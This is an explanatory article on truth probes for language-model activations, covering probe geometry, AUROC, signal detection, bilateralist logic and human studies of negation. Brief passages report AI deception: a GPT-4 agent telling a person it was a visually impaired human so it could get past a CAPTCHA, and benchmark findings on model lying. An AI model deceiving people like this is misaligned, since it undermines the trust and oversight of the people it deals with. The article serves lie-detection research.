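# Why a language model's representation of falsehood may differ from its representation of truth

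## What is a truth probe?

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true or false from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the statement. Researchers build these probes because a model can produce a false sentence even when its activations carry the correct answer. This can happen because the model learns to predict human writing, which includes misconceptions, and developers then train it further to satisfy users or complete tasks.

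Most truth probes return one number, high for true and low for false. This design assumes that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale. The assumption is easy to miss because the two are opposites in logic. People who want to catch a language model's errors and lies need to detect falsehood, so it matters to them whether the model also represents truth and falsehood as opposites.

### Tokens, layers and activations

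A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, drawing on the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probes Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in detail. This model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a six-token sentence produces 192 activations.

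If we treat an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the activations of a thousand sentences form a cloud of points. The prober looks for a direction through the cloud along which true sentences lie towards one end and false sentences towards the other.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", the activation at "The" contains nothing about "round", as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Only the activation at the last token can contain information about the whole sentence, so most researchers record that one.

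The sentences used to train truth probes tend to end with a full stop. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both sentences end with the same token, the full stop, so any difference between their activations at that position must come from something the model computed. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and the difference between the activations mixes the truth of the sentence with the identity of the word.

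### Building one

Training a truth probe requires a set of statements labeled true or false. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) makes true statements from rows in tables of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). It adds scientific facts that ChatGPT wrote and people checked, for a total of 6,084 statements on six topics. To train the probe, a researcher runs each statement through the model, records the activation at the final token in a chosen layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.

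Poulis and colleagues use a typical current method. They subtract the average activation of the training set from every activation, then look for 4,096 weights, one for each number in an activation. The weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, should be near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The list of weights is a direction in the activation space, called the truth direction.

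An even simpler probe needs no fitting. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses the same difference of means to compute a direction for correct answers from fifty labelled examples.

Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation, and four statements gave these invented values:

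| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (5, 3) | 12 |
| Rome is in Italy. | true | (3, 5) | 8 |
| Paris is in Italy. | false | (1, 1) | −8 |
| Rome is in France. | false | (−1, 3) | −12 |

The true statements average (4, 4) and the false ones (0, 2), so the truth direction is their difference, (4, 2). The midpoint between the averages is (2, 3). The probe scores a statement by subtracting the midpoint from its activation, multiplying each number in the result by the corresponding number in the truth direction, and adding the products. For "Paris is in France" that is 3 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 12. The probe classifies statements with positive scores as true and those with negative scores as false, and it gets all four right.

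Suppose a fifth statement, about a city that does not exist, has the activation (3, 1). Its score is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, the same as the score of the midpoint between true and false. Yet the point lies well away from the midpoint, at a right angle to the truth direction, and a probe with a single direction cannot register that kind of displacement.

We could build a falsehood probe from the example by swapping the labels and repeating the calculation, but the result would be (−4, −2), the truth direction reversed. Swapping the labels also reverses the weighted-sum probe's direction. A two-class classifier gives one axis however the model represents truth and falsehood, so a probe's single axis is not evidence that the model has only one.

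### Measuring one

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists number by number, add the results, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If a second set of statements gave the direction (2, 4), its cosine similarity with (4, 2) would be 16/20, or 0.8. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is almost always within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest value can be meaningful.

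The usual measure of how well a probe separates the classes is AUROC. If we draw one true and one false statement at random, AUROC is the chance that the true one gets the higher score. The four statements above form four true–false pairs, and the true statement scores higher in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. If "Rome is in Italy" had scored −9, it would have fallen below "Paris is in Italy", and the AUROC would be three out of four, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance level. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but scores false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found this when they applied early-layer probes trained on affirmative sentences to negated ones.

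AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and leaves open where to draw the line between "true" and "false". Psychologists handle the two matters together with signal detection theory, which Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, applied to people judging COVID-19 headlines. A true headline judged true is a hit. A false headline judged true is a false alarm. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (so that 0.5 becomes 0), the two quantities are:

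- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is 0 when the judge does no better than chance and increases as the judge gets better at telling the classes apart. The criterion is 0 for an unbiased judge, negative for one who leans towards answering "true" and positive for one who leans towards answering "false".

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) gives an example about judging whether sentences sound acceptable that applies directly to truth probes. A judge accepts 20 of 25 good sentences and 10 of 25 bad ones. The hit rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 0.4, so sensitivity (d′) is 1.095 and the criterion (c) is −0.294, which indicates a bias towards acceptance. A stricter judge who accepts 15 of the good sentences and 5 of the bad ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of +0.294.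 The second judge looks better at rejecting bad sentences, but only because their criterion is stricter.

Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook. Just under half were true, but the probe labelled about 70 percent of them true. With activations from the model's 28th layer, it was right 64 percent of the time. They then used some of the sentences to raise the threshold for calling a sentence true from 0.5 to about 0.88. Without any other change to the probe, accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71 percent. So a probe that catches most true statements but misses many false ones may have a badly placed threshold, and researchers need to rule that out before concluding that the model represents falsehood more weakly than truth.

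### How the single axis became standard

The clearest early statement of the symmetry is in Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a probe that needed no labels, for cases where humans cannot tell what is true. Their method takes a yes–no question and writes out both answers as statements. The probe gives the "yes" statement a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" statement a probability p⁻, and training minimises

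(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't sum to one. The second stops the probe from meeting that condition by assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues note that this second term amounts to the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. The loss is 0.01 for a confident pair (0.9 and 0.1), 0.25 for an undecided pair (0.5 and 0.5), and 0.65 for a pair in which neither statement has support (0.1 and 0.1).

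That choice was sensible for their purpose, since they worked with questions that had definite answers and listed less clear-cut cases as future work. On average the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, against 67.2 percent for asking the models directly. But this kind of training pushes the probe's output away from "neither", so the probe is poorly suited to testing whether a model has such a state.

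Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network that could draw curved boundaries, and they made no claim about directions. It still had a single output, the probability that a statement was true, so classifying a statement as false meant giving it a low score. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71 percent with OPT-6.7b and 83 percent with Llama 2 7B.

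Marks and Tegmark introduced the geometric picture by studying how the Llama 2 models represent simple, uncontroversial statements. When they plotted the activations, true and false statements separated clearly. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Shifting activations along the direction that separates true from false statements also changed whether the models labeled a statement true or false.

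*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether such probes just pick up patterns of wording by training classifiers that saw only the words. A word-based classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50 on negated translation statements, while the original probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99. So the direction reflects more than wording, at least on these datasets. The phrase "truth direction" became common in the field even though Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that earlier probes failed on sentences with "not".

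These papers showed that a model's activations carry information about truth, but they were not designed to test whether falsehood has its own signal. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) lists three flawed assumptions in this literature. The first is that truth and falsehood lie on a single axis, which the paper writes as an equation in which the probability that a statement is true equals one minus the probability that its negation is true.

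The inference from the equation to the geometry is more doubtful than the equation itself. Any coherent reasoner satisfies the equation, even one that has no firm view and gives both a statement and its negation a probability of one half. Logic determines how the truth values of a statement and its negation relate, but not how a network stores them. A model could satisfy the equation perfectly and still mark false statements along a separate direction.

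### Falsehood, error and lie

A falsehood is a false statement, whoever wrote it. One example from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset is "Indium is in the Lanthanide group", which the model reads rather than writes.

An error is a false statement that the model produces without representing it as false. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that has begun a sentence about a small Moroccan town with "Tiztoutine has a population of". If the town's population was never in its training data, the model has to guess.

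A lie is a statement that the model produces while representing it as false. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which a GPT-4 agent needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told the person it was a human with impaired vision.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure inaccuracy and lying separately. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false answer about some fact, then ask about the same fact in neutral terms and take a consistent answer as its belief. They count a belief as inaccurate if it differs from the facts, and a statement as a lie if it differs from the belief and is meant to mislead. A lie can therefore be true by accident, if the belief was wrong. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing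 power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

A probe at the final token could classify a slip as a lie, because a model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. Azaria and Mitchell give the sentence "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger". Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so once the model has written "the republic of", it can no longer finish the sentence correctly. The activation at the end of the sentence might mark it as false, even though nothing did when the sentence began.

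The false statements used to train truth probes are mostly ones that a model reads, but the hope is to catch the errors and lies that it writes. A detector could look for a weak or missing truth signal, or for a signal that only falsehood produces. If the single-axis view is right, and "false" is just "not true" inside the model, these two methods are equivalent and one probe is enough. If the model marks falsehood separately, a probe built around truth may miss the errors and lies it was meant to catch.

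## How could falsehood be encoded other than as the opposite of truth?

Reversing the sign of a linear truth probe turns it into a falsehood probe that makes the same mistakes. Its AUROC for detecting false statements equals the original probe's AUROC for detecting true ones, because both are calculated from the same pairs of true and false statements. A researcher who has only true statements, false statements and a linear probe therefore cannot tell whether a model encodes falsehood more weakly than truth, or in a different place.

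The question of whether falsehood is encoded other than as the opposite of truth is meaningful only if the researcher adds something further, such as a class of statements that are neither true nor false, a probe that responds to the shape of a class as well as its position, or a comparison between layers or interventions.

### Statements that are neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad sort statements using two thresholds. A statement is true for a model if the model's support for it reaches one threshold, false if the support for its negation reaches a second threshold, and neither if both fall short. This definition doesn't require a second direction. If both thresholds are 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.5 counts as neither, but it still lies halfway along the true–false scale.

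A second direction comes in only if neither statements lie off the line between true and false. Put the average activation of true statements at (1, 0), that of false statements at (−1, 0) and that of neither statements at (0, h), so that h is the distance from the line. Suppose the classes are equally large. A probe that picks out one class against the rest can take the average of that class and subtract the average of the other two:

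- "is true": (1, 0) − (−1/2, h/2) = (3/2, −h/2)
- "is false": (−1, 0) − (1/2, h/2) = (−3/2, −h/2)

Multiplying these number by number and adding gives (h² − 9)/4. Each direction has a squared length of (h² + 9)/4, so

cosine similarity = (h² − 9) / (h² + 9)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is −1 at h = 0, where they are exactly opposite. It rises to −1/2 at h = √3, where the averages for the true, false and neither statements form an equilateral triangle, and to 0 at h = 3. True and false are still mirror images at every h, since reflecting the picture from left to right swaps them and changes nothing else. The directions stop being opposite because each probe also has to give the neither statements a low score, which tilts both directions the same way.

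Cosine similarities above −1 don't show that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that they do. They also point out that the two directions span a plane rather than a line, but this is true of the mirror-image triangle too, for any h other than 0. Their probes are support vector machines, which place the boundary using the examples nearest to it instead of averages, so the formula does not apply to them exactly. But mirror-image classes would still give any such method directions of the form (a, b) and (−a, b), which are opposite only when b is 0. Their cosines are evidence against all three classes lying along one line.

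The cosine similarity also depends on the mix of statements in the training set. With half as many neither statements as true or false ones, the formula becomes (h² − 25)/(h² + 25), and the same equilateral triangle gives about −0.79 instead of −0.5. An asymmetrical arrangement can also produce the same value as a symmetrical one. With classes of equal size and the neither average at (−1, 1.58), directly above the false average, the cosine similarity is again about −0.5, although the neither average is now much closer to the false average than to the true one.

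A better test is to take statements that are neither true nor false and compare how easily a probe separates them from true statements and from false ones. If the probe could separate them only from true statements, the model would be encoding only truth, and the reverse result would mean it was encoding only falsehood.

A dataset with two labels can also contain a third class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for judging it true or false. Suppose that half of the statements labelled false are like this. Their average is then (−1/2, h/2), and an ordinary two-class probe finds the direction (3/2, −h/2), which is the "is true" direction from the three-class case. In small language models, Vicidomini found that a single axis did increasingly worse than a full linear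 probe as the share of facts the model could not produce rose. Hidden "neither" statements could cause this, but so could other structure in what the model doesn't know.

### Classes that differ in spread

True and false statements can have the same average score along a direction but differ in spread. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with mean 0, but the variance is 1 for true statements and 9 for false ones. False statements then typically lie three times as far from the centre, on either side. The difference of means is zero, so it gives no truth direction, and the scores have an AUROC of 0.5.

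A linear probe can do slightly better than guessing if its threshold is in the right place. Calling every score above 1.57 false gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of about 62 percent, because few true statements score that high. But this rule misses all the false statements with very low scores. Calling a statement true only when its score is within 1.57 of the centre catches false statements at both ends. This rule classifies 88 percent of true statements and 60 percent of false ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of about 74 percent. With ten independent scores like this one, the corresponding rule on total distance is right about 99 percent of the time.

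True statements could fill a small region of the model's representation space, with false ones surrounding it. The model would still represent truth and falsehood differently, but no change of sign would turn one into the other. There is some reason to expect this pattern, since only one country correctly completes "Paris is in" and nearly two hundred complete it falsely. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only linear probes, and they leave open whether other probes would find more complex patterns. Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network could in principle have learned a rule based on distance, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether it did.

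The direct test is to train a linear probe and a distance-based probe on the same activations and compare them on new statements. The true and false statements must be equally varied in topic and wording, or the distance-based probe will detect how varied the sentences are instead of whether they are false.

### Signals that differ in layer or effect

A model might compute a signal for truth in its early layers and one for falsehood only later. A probe trained only on true and false statements cannot show this, because it measures only how well each layer separates the two. Adding statements that are neither true nor false lets a researcher measure, at each layer, how well true statements and false statements can each be separated from this third group. However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad build their third group from invented names, so a probe may respond to the unfamiliar name instead of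 the missing truth value.

The truth and falsehood signals might also differ in how they affect the model's output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad test for causal effects by steering. They take an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and add a direction to the activation at its last token or subtract it. Then they record how the log-probability of "Latvia" changes, compared with that of a random continuation of the same length. Their measure is the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting. This is a sensible way to show that a direction matters, but it hides any asymmetry between the two effects. A direction scores 0.8 whether it raises the log-probability by 0.4 when added and lowers it by 0.4 when subtracted, or raises it by 0.8 when added and does nothing when subtracted. They also steered only with directions trained to pick out truth. Testing for a difference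 would require steering with the "is false" direction too, and reporting the effects of adding and subtracting separately.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which catalogues neurons in the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, gives some evidence that a network can contain both designs. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed list of numbers to an activation, scaled by how active the unit is. Several neurons in the catalogue promote the word "false" and suppress "true", as we would expect on the single-axis view. One in layer 16 promotes "false" and one in layer 17 promotes "true", but both most strongly suppress unrelated word fragments. These are effects on the words the model writes, so a neuron that promotes the word "false" may not respond to false statements.

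### Is rejecting a statement the same as accepting its negation?

Logicians have argued for a century over the similar question of whether rejecting a statement is any different from accepting its negation. For example, they disagree about whether someone who rejects the statement that the accused was in Berlin is simply accepting that the accused was *not* in Berlin.

Gottlob Frege argued in *Negation* (1919) that to judge a statement false is to judge its negation true, so falsehood needs no mark of its own. *Weak Rejection* (Incurvati and Schlöder, 2017) reconstructs his argument step by step. It starts from an inference: if the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder; he was not in Berlin; so he did not commit the murder. Someone can assert the conditional without knowing where the accused was, so the "not" in it must be part of the content rather than an act of rejection.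 If the second premise asserts that same content, the inference needs only the ordinary rule for "if". If the second premise is instead a rejection, we need another rule to connect it to the conditional. Frege also preferred the simpler theory, since two ways of judging require affirmative assertion, negative assertion and a word like "not" for unasserted sentences, whereas one way of judging requires only assertion and "not".

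Timothy Smiley revived the opposing view, that rejecting a claim is different from asserting its negation, in 1996. Ian Rumfitt developed it, and it is now called bilateralism. *Rejection and valuations* (Incurvati and Smith, 2009) uses a plus sign for assertion and a minus sign for rejection. +P and −P are different attitudes to the same content, while +not-P is the same attitude as +P but to a different content. For example, answering "No" to "Was he in Berlin?" rejects the claim that he was in Berlin, while answering "Yes" to "Was he not in Berlin?" asserts that he was not.

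Smiley held that rejecting P is correct exactly when asserting not-P is correct, so in practice the two amount to the same thing. One reason to distinguish them anyway goes back to the logician Rudolf Carnap. The usual rules of logic govern what we may assert given what we have already asserted, and they never lead from truths to a falsehood. But those rules would also hold if every sentence were true, including both P and not-P, so they don't establish that P and not-P exclude each other. Smiley's system has a rule that leads from asserting not-P to rejecting P. This rule would fail if every sentence were true, because asserting not-P would be correct and rejecting P would be incorrect, so adding rejection rules that situation out.

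Huw Price made a related point about conversation, which Schlöder's *Assertion and Rejection* illustrates with poisonous berries. Telling someone that the berries are "not edible" helps only if they already understand that "edible" and "not edible" exclude each other. Otherwise they may accept both. On Frege's economy argument, Schlöder notes that Kent Bendall constructed a version of classical propositional logic with assertion and rejection but no "not" inside sentences. Bendall's version takes two basic notions, as Frege's does, so counting them doesn't decide between the two.

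The bilateralist position shows that two separate signals can always agree. A model could have one signal for "P is false" and another for "not-P is true". If they always rose and fell together, the model would give the same answers as a model with one signal, and only a test on the activations could distinguish the two models.

Rejecting a statement is not equivalent to asserting its negation when people say "no" for reasons other than falsity. Schlöder borrows an example from the philosopher Imogen Dickie: "Did Homer write the Iliad? No! Actually Homer did not exist." This speaker would also reject "Homer did not write the Iliad" for the same reason. Incurvati and Schlöder give a more everyday example: "Will there be a seminar talk tomorrow? No, not as far as I know." They call these weak rejections, and take the basic function of rejection to be refraining from committing to a statement,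 which is milder than refusing to commit to it. A strong rejection also commits the speaker to the negation. Others use "rejection" more strictly. *A Paradox of Rejection* presents denial as an opinion as strong as assertion, and different from suspending judgement.

These two kinds of rejection correspond to the two ways of detecting falsehood in a model. A detector that looks for a weak truth signal flags every statement the model does not represent as true, including those it represents as neither true nor false. A detector for falsehood should flag only the statements the model represents as false.

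The same ambiguity affects which statements researchers label as neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes choice negation from exclusion negation. If there is no Santa, "Santa is not white" is neither true nor false under choice negation, but true under exclusion negation. The sentence "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging" contains invented words, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label it as neither, which is consistent with choice negation. A model that treated "not" as exclusion negation might reasonably mark the sentence true, which would count as an error under their labels.

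### Told true and told false

In ordinary logic, false means not true, so the situations in which a sentence is true determine those in which it is false, as *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic* explains. In the 1970s, Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for a computer that answers questions from several sources, which may conflict or provide no information. The computer records separately whether any source has told it that a statement is true and whether any has told it that the statement is false. Each statement is therefore marked true only, false only, both or neither.

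We can write these records as coordinates, with "told true" first and "told false" second: (1, 0) for true only, (0, 1) for false only, (1, 1) for both and (0, 0) for neither. This is the purest form of the separate-signal view. Suppose we take only the true-only, false-only and neither classes, and measure the direction to each class from the average of the other two. The directions to true-only and false-only then have a cosine similarity of −0.8, which is closer to opposite than in the equilateral triangle. If we measure from the neither point instead, the two directions are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The choice of baseline can therefore make two independent signals look nearly opposite.

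A single-axis probe on such a system would in effect subtract "told false" from "told true". "True" would score 1 and "false" −1, while "both" and "neither" would each score 0, even though "both" means conflicting evidence and "neither" means no evidence. The standard ordering of Belnap's values has the same limitation, because an increase in truth is also a decrease in falsity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*. Truth and falsity get separate orderings only in a larger system with sixteen values, designed for a computer that receives reports from other computers of Belnap's kind.

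Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, applied Belnap's idea to language models. They took 400 question–answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and prompted models once to verify each answer and once to refute it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick together gave these results:

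| Benchmark | Verified only | Refuted only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 21% | 38% | 30% | 11% |
| SimpleQA | 23% | 36% | 31% | 11% |

The proportions in the table imply a correlation of about −0.2 between the two verdicts on both benchmarks. If refuting were just the reverse of verifying, the correlation would be −1 and the last two columns would be empty.

This is not good evidence of two signals inside the models, because a prompt that asks for a refutation encourages the model to produce one. Results also differed greatly between model families. In a breakdown of the SimpleQA results, GPT models both verified and refuted 59 percent of answers and almost never did neither, while Claude models did both for about 20 percent and neither for about 30 percent. Allen and colleagues also report that asking both questions raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over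 the two classes, by about six points. But they calculated that score only on the answers that received a clear verdict, a little over half of the total, and compared it with a single-question score on all the answers, so leaving out the hard cases could account for the gain.

### Tests for each kind of difference

| Possible difference | What it would look like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is off the true–false line | Three averages form a triangle, possibly a symmetrical one | Measure the distance of neither statements from the line |
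| The model marks only truth, or only falsehood | Neither statements lie among the false ones, or among the true ones | Compare true against neither with false against neither |
| Unequal spread | One class surrounds the other | Compare a distance-based probe with a linear one on new statements |
| Different layers | One class stands out from neither earlier than the other | Repeat both comparisons with neither at every layer |
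| Different causal effects | Equal pushes towards true and false have unequal effects | Steer along each direction and report each effect separately |
| Independent signals | Conflicting evidence raises both signals | Score truth and falsehood separately on statements with support on both sides |

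## How do people process false and negated sentences?

Falsehood and negation are different properties of a sentence. "A robin is a truck" is false and affirmative, while "A robin is not a truck" is true and negated. Psychologists have timed people's judgements of such sentences since the 1960s. In the best-known experiments, people are slower to judge false sentences than true ones when the sentences are affirmative, but tend to be slower on the true ones when the sentences are negated. These results therefore don't show that recognising falsehood takes extra work in general.

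### Stars and pluses

Herbert Clark and William Chase introduced the standard experiment in *On the Process of Comparing Sentences against Pictures* (1972). A participant sees a star and a plus sign, one above the other, with a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus", and answers "true" or "false" as quickly as possible.

People usually judge true affirmative sentences fastest, followed by false affirmatives, false negatives and true negatives. A negative sentence such as "Star isn't above plus" therefore usually takes longer to judge when it is true than when it is false.

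Clark and Chase explained this order by proposing that people put the sentence and the picture into the same format before comparing them. The format has an inner proposition, such as "star above plus", and a polarity marker around it, which is either affirmative or negative. The marker for a picture is always affirmative. Cheng and Huang (1980), in *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures*, describe how the comparison then works:

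1. The person starts with a provisional answer, the truth index, set to "true".
2. They compare the two inner propositions and flip the index if these differ.
3. They compare the two polarity markers and flip the index if these differ.
4. They give whatever answer the index now holds.

Suppose the sentence is "Star isn't above plus" and the plus is on top. The sentence's inner proposition, "star above plus", doesn't match the picture, so the index flips to "false". The polarity markers don't match either, so the index flips back to "true", which is the right answer.

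Each flip takes time, and the model also assumes that a negated sentence takes longer to put into the common format. If we write m for the cost of an inner mismatch and n for the whole cost of negation, the model predicts these times:

| Condition | Sentence | On top | Inner proposition | Polarity | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | Star is above plus | star | match | match | 0 |
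| False affirmative | Star is above plus | plus | mismatch | match | m |
| False negative | Star isn't above plus | star | match | mismatch | n |
| True negative | Star isn't above plus | plus | mismatch | mismatch | m + n |

Because n is larger than m, response times in the four conditions follow the usual order. False sentences take m longer than true ones if they are affirmative, and m less if they are negated. Adding two fixed amounts of time therefore produces what looks like a complicated interaction between truth and polarity.

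The table also implies that falsehood itself adds no processing time, since the average extra time is (m + n)/2 for both the two true conditions and the two false ones. Psychologists' name for m, "falsification time", is misleading because m is the time added by a mismatch between the picture and the sentence with any "not" removed. That mismatch makes an affirmative sentence false but a negated sentence true.

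The response times don't require the truth index to start at "true", a starting value that may suggest people believe by default. Cheng and Huang's model, in which people set the index only after comparing the inner propositions, fits the times equally well.

### Mismatch and negation as separate costs

Clark and Chase attributed the extra time for mismatch and for negation to largely the same operation, finding a difference and flipping the index. Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just went further in 1975 with a model in which a person who finds a mismatch notes it and restarts the whole comparison, so the response time depends only on the number of comparisons. In a later version, for tasks where the sentence comes before the picture, a false affirmative needs one more comparison than a true affirmative, a false negative four more, and a true negative five more.

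Cheng and Huang tested whether falsity and negation slow people down for the same reason. In their first experiment, 30 students in Taiwan judged Chinese sentences such as "The figure on the right is a triangle" against pictures that were either clear or overlaid with random dots. False affirmatives took 199 milliseconds longer than true ones with clear pictures, and 153 milliseconds longer with the dots. The delay from negation changed little, from about 254 milliseconds with clear pictures to 272 with the dots. If both delays came from comparing finished representations, making the picture harder to see should have left both unchanged.

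The same experiment shows a weakness in the additive model. The model predicts that a mismatch adds the same amount of time for affirmative and negated sentences, but with clear pictures it added 199 milliseconds for affirmatives and only 120 for negatives. Cheng and Huang note that earlier studies also consistently found unequal increases. They suggest that the steps in judging a negated sentence may overlap in time, in which case we can't work out the length of each step by subtraction.

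We can use the same figures to estimate how much falsehood slows people down. False sentences were 199 milliseconds slower than true ones when affirmative and 120 milliseconds faster when negated, so on average they were about 40 milliseconds slower. That is small compared with the delay from negation. People also had to press the "false" button for every false sentence, and they may be slower to press that button, so even the 40 milliseconds may not come from recognising falsehood.

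In the second experiment, 25 students read a sentence such as "These dots are red" or "These dots aren't red", then saw coloured dots and named the colour aloud. After the affirmative sentence, they took 637 milliseconds to name the colour it mentioned and 716 to name a different one. After the negated sentence, the times were 638 and 721. Reading "aren't red" therefore made red quicker to name than other colours, by about as much as reading "are red" did.

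Cheng and Huang conclude that part of the mismatch effect arises before any comparison, while people are still taking in the picture. This is plausible, but the experiment made "not" easy to ignore. On every trial the students also had to write down the colour word from the sentence, and they could do that without remembering whether the sentence had affirmed or denied that colour.

The third experiment recorded errors as well as times. Another 30 students judged sentences about coloured dots, with the four types either mixed together or separated into affirmative and negated blocks. The percentages of wrong answers were:

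| Condition | Mixed together | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| False affirmative | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| False negative | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| True negative | 14.5 | 9.2 |

Negation significantly increased errors, but inner mismatches did not. Falsehood caused no extra errors, with average error rates in the mixed blocks of 8.7 percent for true sentences and about 7.8 percent for false ones.

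In a signal detection analysis of these errors, sensitivity (d′) in the mixed blocks was about 3.6 for affirmative sentences and 2.3 for negated ones, while the criterion stayed near zero, moving from about −0.10 to +0.08. So "not" made the students worse at telling true from false without giving them much of a bias towards either answer.

Separating the sentences into blocks also reduced the mismatch effect, but did not significantly change the delay caused by negation. Cheng and Huang propose that people first prepare the answer that would be right without the "not", then have to suppress it and give the opposite one. Under this account, people still have to suppress the first answer even when they know that every sentence in a block is negated. Suppression can also fail, which would explain why negation produces so many errors.

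### A brain response to mismatch

Response times measure the whole process, from reading a sentence to pressing a button. Electrodes on the scalp can record brain activity during that process. One such signal, the N400, is a negative voltage change that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit its context. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported it in 1980, using sentences with absurd endings, such as "He spread the warm bread with socks." The N400 was larger for more absurd endings and did not appear when the last word made sense but was in larger type.

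The N400 might have been a response to falsehood, since an absurd ending usually makes a sentence false. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) used negation to separate a sentence's falsehood from the unrelatedness of its words. "A sparrow is a vehicle" is false and "A sparrow is not a vehicle" is true, but "sparrow" and "vehicle" are equally unrelated in both. Participants saw the sentences in parts and judged whether they were true.

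For affirmative sentences, the voltage was more negative when the sentence was false, from about 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last word appeared. For negated sentences, it was more negative when the sentence was true. So the response depended on the mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle", regardless of whether the whole sentence was true.

If we used the N400 to detect falsehood, it would work on affirmative sentences and give reversed answers on negated ones. Someone who tested only affirmative sentences could easily mistake it for a falsehood signal. Poulis and colleagues found the same reversal with early-layer probes in language models.

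Fischler and colleagues concluded that people understand the proposition first and deal with "not" afterwards, which psychologists call the two-step account. The N400 result and the response times together made a good case for it. But the N400 response could reflect how unexpected the last word was, so it doesn't prove that readers had ignored the "not" up to that point. Even a reader who had fully understood "A sparrow is not a" would have had little reason to expect "vehicle" next, because almost any noun would make the sentence true.

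### Does "not bad" become "good"?

In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) asked 78 people to read phrases such as "really good" or "really not good" one word at a time. The participants rated the meaning of each phrase by moving a mouse along a scale, such as "bad" to "good". The cursor's movement gives a more continuous record than a button press. The study used six pairs of opposite adjectives, including "cold" and "hot", and "slow" and "fast".

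With affirmative phrases, the cursor headed towards the adjective from about 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, and stayed on that side. With negated phrases such as "not good", the cursor on average first moved towards "good", between 450 and 580 milliseconds, and headed for the opposite side only from 700 milliseconds.

The participants had received feedback on their ratings, which could have affected how they moved the cursor, so Zuanazzi and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback on 55 new people. The cursor again moved towards the adjective first, between 400 and 650 milliseconds, and towards its opposite from 910 milliseconds. The evidence for the first movement (p = 0.04 and 0.02 in the two experiments) was weaker than for the reversal, but finding it twice makes it more convincing.

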